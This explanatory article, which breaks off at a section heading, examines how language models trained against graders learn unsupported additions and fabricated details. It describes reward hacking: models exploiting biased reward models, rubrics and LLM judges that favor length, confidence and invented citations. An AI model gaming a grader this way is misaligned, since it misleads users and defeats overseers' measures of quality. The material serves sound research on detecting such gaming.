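# Unsupported Additions as Reward Hacking, and What Faithfulness Metrics Can Catch

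## Faithfulness to a source, unsupported additions and training against a grader

Language models often work from an existing text, called the source. They summarize a news article, translate a sentence or answer a question from a manual, and the reader expects the result to be based on the source. Models often add a date, a cause or some background that the source neither states nor implies, and these unsupported additions can read as smoothly as the text around them. *LEMON* (2026), a work on monitoring language models, gives a typical example. An article reported only the hours of an airport worker's shift, but a small model's summary added that the man had been working overtime, that he was reportedly exhausted and that Alaska Airlines was investigating.

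Developers commonly train such models further against a grader, which scores outputs during training. The grader can be human raters, a model that imitates them, another language model acting as judge, or an automatic metric. If it gives higher scores to outputs with unsupported additions, training can teach the model to add more. This would be a form of reward hacking, because the training score would rise without an improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. Automatic metrics that compare an output with its source might help detect this, but what they can detect depends on some distinctions that are easy to miss.

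### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement of an output with its source. Factuality is agreement of the output with the world, whatever the source contains. A short invented source shows how the two come apart:

> The Harbour Bridge closed on Monday after inspectors found a cracked beam. Repairs will take about two weeks. Buses are using North Road.

Suppose two models summarize the source. Output A repeats the first two sentences. Output B does the same and then adds, "The bridge, built in 1962, carries 40,000 vehicles a day." Researchers check outputs like these by splitting them into claims, short statements that a checker can verify one at a time. The source supports all three claims in Output A: the bridge closed on Monday, inspectors found a cracked beam, and repairs will take about two weeks. Output B has five claims, and the source doesn't support the two about the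 construction date and the traffic.

The source neither confirms nor contradicts the year or the traffic figure. If the city's records give 1962, that claim is factual but still unfaithful to the source. If the bridge closed on a Sunday and the source has the day wrong, Output A is faithful but false. A metric with access only to the source can't be used to distinguish a true addition from an invented one. A fact-checker with a search engine could pass all of Output B without noticing that two of its claims aren't in the source.

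Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They count as a hallucination any part of a summary that the document does not support, which excludes paraphrase and sound inference. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. One of their test articles covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London and named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One summarizer described Khan as a former mayor of London, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic.

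In the bridge example, "Repairs will take about two months" would be an intrinsic hallucination, and Output B's extra sentence is an extrinsic one. Most intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, but Maynez and colleagues also classify as intrinsic a summary that calls Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article does not confirm.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, defines the two terms differently from Maynez. It uses "extrinsic" only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for anything the input doesn't support. Output B's extra sentence is therefore extrinsic under Maynez's definition but intrinsic under the one in *HalluLens*, so readers comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers need to check which definition each paper uses. The term "unsupported addition" avoids this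 ambiguity. It covers what Maynez calls extrinsic, whether the added content is true or false.

### True additions

Some unsupported additions are true and useful. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example in which a BBC article refers to "Mr Juncker", and a summary by the model BART calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. His title and first name are not in the article, but both are correct and help readers who do not follow European politics.

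Cao and colleagues also had five annotators label 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries. The source articles supported 1,921 of these items, and another 55 misrepresented something in the article. The remaining 862 were additions, of which just over half (441) proved true and 421 were either false or impossible to confirm online.

Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the hallucinations from their best system were erroneous, a much higher share than Cao found. Part of the difference is probably due to what each study counted. Maynez's annotators judged each summary as a whole, so one wrong detail made it erroneous, whereas Cao's annotators judged each item separately. The systems also differed. Neither figure applies universally, and a claim about what share of additions is true means little without the unit of counting.

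The problem persists in stronger models. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. They split each summary into claims and checked the claims twice, against the source alone and against the source plus evidence from the web. On four datasets, the human summaries scored higher than the models' even with the source alone. The exception was SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for lay readers. Its human summaries scored 0.689 with the source alone, below all five models (0.724 to 0.752). With web evidence added, the human score rose to about the level of the other datasets. Science writers often add correct explanations that are not in the paper.

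Liu and colleagues conclude that people more often add context on purpose and models more often fabricate. The SciNews reversal fits that reading, although the scores measure support, not intention. Liu's team also gave the models different instructions, inviting accessible explanations of technical terms for SciNews but forbidding information from outside the source for the other four datasets. So whether an addition is a fault depends on the assignment. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that are true and improve the summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on the point. Under a strict assignment, though, even a true addition can be a fault. The judge in *LEMON* flagged a correct explanation of DNA replication as baseless because the passage did not contain it.

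### Training against a grader

Preference optimization trains a generator, the model that writes the outputs, to produce outputs that a grader prefers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI developed the method for summaries. They started with a model trained to imitate the short summaries Reddit users write of their own posts. Hired labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one; the released data contain 64,832 such comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give each summary a single score predicting how likely people were to prefer it. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the generator (called the "policy" in that field) so that its summaries scored higher.

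The generator does not chase the number without restraint. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the source, y an output, r the grader's score, π the generator under training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the generator's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

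*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the bridge example, suppose the starting model writes Output A and Output B equally often, and the grader scores B higher by 0.2. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes B about 7.4 times as often as A. With β at 0.5, the ratio is about 1.5. A stronger penalty reduces the shift towards B but never reverses it.

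The KL penalty also applies to any drift from the starting model, regardless of content. If the starting model already writes B, the version with the extra sentence, most of the time, the penalty discourages removing that sentence just as it would otherwise discourage adding one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve true quality for a given amount of drift, though this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

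Three algorithms recur in the literature:

- PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes outputs that score better than expected more likely, and clips the objective so that a single update gains nothing from a very large change.
- GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several outputs for the same input and uses their average score as the baseline, which saves training a separate model to estimate the expected score.
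- DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusts the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

PPO and GRPO remain the main frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). For unsupported additions, the choice between them matters less than what the grader rewards. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) argue that how an algorithm reaches high rewards is a separate issue from whether bad outputs receive them. If the grader prefers outputs with unsupported additions, both algorithms push the model towards producing them.

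The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO normalizes scores by the mean and standard deviation of the group. Suppose a group contains four summaries of the bridge notice, two like A that score 0.70 and two like B that score 0.72. Their normalized scores are minus one and plus one, just as they would be if the gap were ten times larger. When nothing else separates the outputs in a group, a tiny bonus for additions therefore affects training as much as a large one would.

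### When a rising score counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the training score, the proxy, rises while the true quality stays flat or falls. Pang and colleagues use nearly this definition for text generation, under the name "reward gaming". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal version, which is stricter because it requires an actual loss. In their terms a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way:

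$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. One policy that always writes Output A and another that always writes Output B are enough, given a grader that likes the extra sentence and a reader who wanted only what the notice contains. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies practically every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does and the trivial case where one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. This is a result about possibility. It does not predict that a given training run will find the bad policy, and for that one needs experiments.

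Training against a grader is usually described as improving both the score and the true quality of the outputs at first, then lowering the true quality while the score keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern when they optimized summaries too hard against an early reward model. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the true objective and the score the proxy gap, and describe hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that score well but serve the objective badly. They find this gap with every type of grader, whether human, AI or programmatic, because each compresses what people want into a simpler signal.

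*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that exploit a flawed reward from hacks that exploit holes in the training environment, such as bugs. Unsupported additions that earn reward are the first kind, because the wrong output scores higher even though the model hasn't tampered with anything or broken any scoring rule.

Before calling a rise in additions reward hacking, an evaluator has to decide what the task permits, because that determines whether the additions improve or reduce true quality. If the task is to write a lay summary, a model that learns to add more correct background may be getting better at it. The same increase makes the output worse if the model was told to stay within the source, even if every added fact is true.

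### Additions from the data and additions from the grader

A model can also learn to add unsupported facts from its training data, without any grader. The best-known case is XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles widely used in faithfulness research. XSum treats the introductory sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the document. Journalists put facts in that first sentence that they do not repeat later, so the summary often contains facts missing from the document.

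Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine the reference summaries of 500 articles. Only 23.1% were faithful, and 73.1% contained extrinsic material. A summary failed only if all three annotators had marked the same word, so the standard was not harsh. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same rate of faithful references, with its own raters judging that the article supported 23.6% of them in a sample of 100.

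A model trained to imitate such summaries learns to add material that isn't in the article. The four systems that Maynez and colleagues examined were all trained by imitation alone, with no preference grader, and between 63.3% and 71.5% of their summaries contained extrinsic material. Much of this habit could be copied from the noisy reference summaries, but they don't fully explain it, since the system with the best pretraining produced the most faithful summaries from the same data.

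An addition that a grader has rewarded arises differently. The generator sometimes includes the addition and sometimes doesn't, outputs with it score higher, and the next update makes it more likely. An ordinary slip, such as a misread number, earns no extra reward, so the reward doesn't make it more common. Imitation can also supply the additions that later get rewarded. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the generator already produces occasionally, and imitating references like XSum's ensures that it produces unsupported additions. A grader that measures overlap with the reference would reward this inherited habit directly. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) points out that when references contain unsupported information, such metrics give credit to outputs with similar unsupported information.

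An unsupported addition such as "built in 1962" looks the same whether the model learned the habit from journalists' writing or from raters' preferences, so a single output can't show which. Identifying the cause requires comparing the model's outputs on the same sources before and after preference optimization. A habit learned from journalists' writing is already present before that stage, and the remedy is cleaner training data. If additions become more frequent as the grader's score rises, the grader is probably rewarding them.

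## Why graders reward content that the source does not support

A grader can favor unsupported additions before any training. Extra detail is visible at once, but checking it against the source takes work. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates when this makes an addition worthwhile.

Suppose each added claim earns credit *a* because it makes the output look more informative. The grader checks the claim against the source with probability *c*, and subtracts *b* if the source doesn't support it. The expected gain from one unsupported claim is

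$$a - c\,b$$

so adding it pays whenever c is below a/b. With a = 1 and b = 5, the break-even point is checking one claim in five. A grader that checks only one in ten makes each addition worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.5.

In the bridge example, Output B's two unsupported claims therefore put it one point ahead of Output A on average, even though each claim the grader catches lowers B's score by a net four points. If the grader checked three claims in ten, each addition would lower B's score by half a point on average, and B would average one point less than A.

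Many graders compare two outputs instead of scoring each one, as the labelers did in OpenAI's summarization work. If the checks are independent, the probability that both of B's added claims go unchecked is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so B wins 81% of the comparisons. B would win just as often if the penalty were ten times as large, because a comparison records only which output won. Strong disapproval of fabrication therefore has little effect on comparison data unless the grader also checks more often.

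A grader without the source can't check claims against it, so c is zero. It may still recognize a false claim from its own knowledge, but it can't tell a supported detail from a plausible invented one. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument earn the same score.

The credit *a* is higher when the rubric mostly awards points for what an output includes, and it may be negative when the grader scores long outputs lower.

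### How a learned reward picks up the wrong pattern

A reward model learns these values from labeled examples. Pang and colleagues describe three reasons the model can come to reward a bad pattern: errors in the labels, correlations that occur naturally in the data, and cases the data don't cover.

They demonstrated the effect of label errors with Sudoku. The generator received the first 36 to 80 cells of a grid and had to write the rest. The reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids, half labeled valid and half invalid. The researchers deliberately labeled 500 invalid grids as valid, 0.05% of the data. These were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

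The classifier was 99.3% accurate on its test split, which contained very few grids of this kind. Yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it. During reinforcement learning, the generator soon came to exploit this weakness. About 85% of its grids ended in 7 and the average reward rose above 0.8, but the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A generator that only imitated the grids labeled valid, including the planted errors, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

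Raters who never look up dates could introduce a similar error into summarization data. They would consistently approve summaries with invented dates, and a reward model trained on those labels could learn to score summaries higher for including dates.

A reward model can also go wrong when its training labels are right. In a Chinese-to-English translation experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had correctly labeled 98.3% of the occurrences of "..." as free of error, but during reinforcement learning "..." spread to more than three quarters of the sampled translations. Scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training. In another run, the translation model overused the word "conduct" and wrote that countries "have been able to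 conduct the evidence" where the reference translation described them reporting evidence of Zika transmission.

If the better summaries in a dataset also tend to be more detailed, a reward model may likewise learn to reward detail whether or not the source supports it.

Finally, a reward model may have to score outputs unlike any in its training data. Pang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer, with the reward coming from a classifier that judged whether articles supported a summary. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens (words or pieces of words), but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summarizer's outputs had two or fewer. In a translation experiment, they used BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, as the reward. Very few of the rated translations were highly repetitive, and BLEURT did not penalize repetition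 in long translations. As BLEURT scores rose, long translations became more repetitive.

None of these experiments involved an invented fact. They show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because they used small, specialized models and the Sudoku errors were planted. Whether the same thing happens with unsupported additions depends on what graders prefer, which researchers have measured separately for people and for models.

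### Human raters

Factual errors have little influence on people's overall ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate the quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions from 1 to 5, and asked a separate group to mark specific errors in the same texts. The raters saw the inputs, including the articles being summarized.

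The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did "inconsistency", which meant misrepresenting or changing information from the request. That definition fits an altered figure better than an added one, so the result is only indirect evidence about additions.

Attentive raters can still miss subtle errors, especially in confident prose. Hosking and colleagues slipped in some outputs that belonged to a different input, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive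 outputs. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although better answers may simply be more assertive. An addition like "built in 1962" usually comes without hedging, so raters may be less likely to question it.

Citations should make an answer easier to check, because a reader can open the cited page. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) evaluated four search engines that write answers with citations, using 1,450 queries. Annotators rated how useful each answer seemed before they examined the cited pages. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

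The engines with more accurate citations also seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96:

| Search engine | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

This correlation comes from only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues suspect it arises because some engines copy from web pages, which produces well-supported sentences that may not answer the question. For example, when asked what drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. If this explanation is right, the annotators were penalizing irrelevance, and the result is weak evidence that people like unsupported content for its own sake. Even so, a grader that relied on these usefulness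 ratings would have ranked the engine with the least accurate citations first.

A much larger dataset shows more directly how little users care whether sources support an answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous models. Most of the models had web search. In a statistical model fitted to the votes, longer answers were more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.334), and so were answers with more citations (0.209).

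For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page it cited. Claims with supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and claims with irrelevant citations had nearly the same, 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect. Voters could open the links but were not asked to check them.

Some of the "irrelevant" cases were close to unsupported additions. Miroyan and colleagues found models inventing a connection to the cited page or drawing inferences that went slightly beyond it. The analysis is correlational, though, so some other quality of these answers may explain the votes. The preference for longer answers was also weaker for simple factual lookups, where the coefficient for length was less than half as large.

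In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) experimentally varied whether chatbot answers had zero, one or five citations, and whether those citations were relevant or random. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations, as the simple model would predict. However, participants chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they already distrusted the answer. The study also measured trust, which is not quite the same as preferring one answer to another.

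### Length and detail in reward models and LLM judges

Reward models can learn the same preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier work that found longer responses are over-represented among the ones people choose in preference datasets.

The models can also exaggerate these preferences or develop different ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three LLM judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. The study used 100 questions per feature, collected three human judgments per pair and gave the graders no source document. The models chose the more verbose answer 60.1% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

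Reward models often preferred the vague answers where people did not, which complicates the idea that graders reward detail. The vague answers made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a specific answer explained that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version listed general benefits for weight, health and well-being. The number of points an answer covers may affect these graders' scores more than how precise the points are. A bland addition to the bridge summary, such as "The bridge is an important route for commuters", might then earn as much credit as an invented date.

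Some newer graders are biased toward shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either short or padded to about 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

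LLM judges also vary in how much they favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some model families favored padded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All of them tended to choose the longer answer, correctly, when it was complete and the shorter one was cut off. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, with every score below 0.011. The paper cautions that this result comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length.

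A developer can't assume that a grader rewards length, and has to test the one in use. A grader without a length bias can still reward an unsupported addition, even one as short as "built in 1962". But padding can make an answer much longer without adding any new claims.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias in a reward model, such as a preference for length, redirects training towards other features that the model wrongly associates with quality. It also cites evidence that two common corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

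A preference for confident wording was more consistent. All five reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The graders had no source document in these tests either. Training a generator against such a reward model could teach it to state uncertain additions as plain fact.

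### Invented references

An invented reference is an unsupported addition that also makes the rest of an answer look better supported. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect, which it calls "authority bias", in a benchmark of 12 biases. Its example cites volume 4 of a made-up work, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, for the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Another of the 12, "concreteness bias", is a preference for answers with specific details such as numbers and technical terms.

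Zhou and colleagues tested 18 graders, both reward models and LLM judges, by showing them an instruction and the candidate responses. To separate bias from ordinary mistakes, they counted only cases that the judge got right before the researchers altered the response. They found significant biases in both groups, although the pattern varied by grader.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, measured the effect of invented references on three recent judges. For each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, they paired a correct answer with a wrong one. A language model added fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer. The judges had no document to check against. The researchers also tried two remedies, warning the judge about this bias beforehand and having it review its decision afterwards. The table gives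 the share of pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | With a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With an ordinary prompt, the weakest judge did about as well as chance. The invented references may not account for every error, because the procedure also made the correct answers less appealing. But warning the judges specifically about false authority improved accuracy by 12 to 24 percentage points, which suggests that the references caused a good part of the errors. Confident wording alone misled the judges much less. In a separate test where the wrong answers sounded certain and the correct ones hesitant, the three judges still chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

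The reviews also show that a grader can spot a fabrication and still reward it. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose the wrong answer in 106 cases, and reviewing its decision corrected only 28 of them. Yin and colleagues report that during the review the model typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its choice was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Under the simple model, checking more often would not have helped in these cases, because the penalty *b* for a fabrication was too small.

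### Graders that can see the source

Most of these tests of reward models and LLM judges used open questions without a source document. A grader that is given the source can check the answer against it, but may not do so. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues in which judges that assessed citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify. It also cites a study in which judges did not react to edits that should have changed their verdict.

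ContextualJudgeBench tests this ability directly in question answering and summarization. A grader gets some context and two responses, and has to pick the better response given that context. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested a range of graders on it and found that most open-weight models and specialist reward models did only slightly better than chance. Many graders favored the shorter response, which helped when the criterion was conciseness but hurt when it was completeness. Training on such comparisons improved results in most categories, so the weakness is at least partly fixable.

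The same graders often preferred an attempted answer to a refusal, even when the context didn't contain enough information to answer. Suppose a user gives a model the bridge notice and asks when the bridge was built. The faithful response is to say that the notice doesn't give a date, but a grader with this preference would often choose an answer like "1962".

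## What preference training does to unsupported content

A grader that favors unsupported additions gives a model a reason to add more, but the model may not learn to do so. To call additions reward hacking, a researcher would need to show three things:

1. After training, the model makes unsupported additions more often than the model it started from.
2. The training grader rewards the additions, so deleting one lowers the output's score.
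3. A judge who checks the source rates the output worse.

For the bridge notice, this means counting how often each model writes something like "built in 1962", rescoring the summaries without those sentences, and asking a judge who has the notice to compare the two models' summaries. In translation, the researcher would count over-translations, which add content that isn't in the source sentence.

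Each step rules out a different explanation. If additions were just as common before training, the model probably learned them by imitation. If deleting them leaves the score unchanged, they are a side effect of training for something else. If a careful judge doesn't object to them, the assignment may have allowed them. Experiments usually include only some of these steps, and some of the most detailed use open questions without a source document.

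### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. Each question came with its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. During training, a language model called the verifier decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the share of the rubric's weight that the answer earned:

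$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the verifier considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise.

The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they did not use to compute the reward. On the starting model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on about 92% in both fields.

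They then measured how much of the model's progress was real. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what they call the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

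By the end of the weak verifier's medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new credit. This share rose similarly in larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the model trained with the strong one finished at 0.316. Because the panel is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses the model's own probabilities.

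The exploitation rates are evidence of reward hacking, but they don't measure unsupported additions. Most of the verifiers' mistakes involved missing content. In 36.0% of 53,447 cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, and in another 34.6% it credited something the answer didn't state. The rest were loose matches, such as accepting a related concept in place of the right one.

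The strong verifier's medical run is more relevant to additions. When the three panel models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
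|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The instructions for judging without the rubric probably contributed to this reversal. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Without them, the judges might have given more credit for the extra detail. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Among the 718 pairs where both ways of judging produced a winner, the judges without a rubric favored the starting model in 407, or 57%.

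Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics left out. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, while only 8.6% rewarded the absence of faults such as errors and fabrications. Suppose a rubric has nine points for content and one for accuracy. A model that adds three points' worth of content but loses the accuracy point for a false statement still gains two points.

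The trained model's answers fit this incentive. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. They also contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones. But meeting more presence criteria was almost uncorrelated with the proportion of claims that were wrong (−0.008). The extra errors seem to have come mainly from the larger number of claims, each about as reliable as before.

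Errors increased, and the judges rated the answers worse. It is unclear whether the false claims themselves earned reward, because the evidence for that link is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues leave controlled experiments to future work. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the results.

The questions had no source document, and the judges relied on their own medical knowledge, so the study measured factuality rather than faithfulness. A rubric for a source-based task could create the same incentive, for example by awarding a point for the bridge's age when the notice doesn't give it.

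### More facts, both right and wrong

Training on ordinary preferences can also make answers longer and add errors. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first trained Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, to imitate human-written answers to 3,200 instructions. The model then graded its own answers for how well they followed instructions, and the researchers used these grades as preferences for DPO. An automatic fact-checker counted the correct and wrong facts per answer before and after DPO:

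| Test set | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca Fact (general factual questions) | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA (knowledge-intensive questions) | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The answers became 22% to 69% longer, and the numbers of wrong and correct facts both increased on all three sets. On Alpaca Fact, the share of facts that were correct also increased. Whether this training made the model less factual therefore depends on whether one measures the number of errors or the share of facts that are correct.

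The increase in errors seems to come from the preferences, since DPO can also reduce them. When Lin and colleagues trained only on pairs ranked by factual accuracy, wrong facts per biography fell from 26.8 to 23.9.

Accurate examples don't guarantee an accurate model, though. In a smaller experiment, Llama-2 7B wrote the preferred biographies with the help of retrieved documents and the rejected ones from memory. The preferred biographies had 55.4% of their facts correct, compared with 39.1% for the rejected ones. Yet after DPO the model made 34.9 errors per biography, up from 22.0 before any fine-tuning, and 23.5% of its facts were correct.

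Lin and colleagues think this training made the model more likely to supply details it had not learned. The preferred biographies were based on documents that the model no longer had when it wrote its own. Preference data for summarization could pose the same risk if the preferred summaries use information from outside the source.

A reward model can add to the problem by overrating claims it can't assess accurately. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a reward model's scores for claims on unfamiliar subjects drift toward the scores of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If most of those examples had high scores, the model will score such claims highly whether or not they are true.

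In their experiments with biographies and plot descriptions, each correct fact was worth two points and each wrong fact cost three. If a fact is correct with probability p, its expected score is

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$$

so stating it is worthwhile only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. Suppose that only 30% of a model's claims about an obscure person are correct, but the reward model scores them as if 80% were. An added claim should cost the model 1.5 points on average, but it earns 1 point instead.

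Kang and colleagues compared two reward models built on Llama 2 7B. The standard one learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which could be correct on subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2. The other learned from Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly wrong on those subjects, so this model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

Only the standard reward model vastly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects. Generators trained against the two reward models produced similar numbers of correct facts, but the one trained against the standard model produced many more false ones. This is good evidence that a grader's errors can cause errors in the output. But the comparison is between two trained generators, so it doesn't by itself show that the standard reward model raised errors above the starting level. The experiment also used no source document, and a grader that can check claims against one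 needs to guess less.

### Convincing answers about a passage

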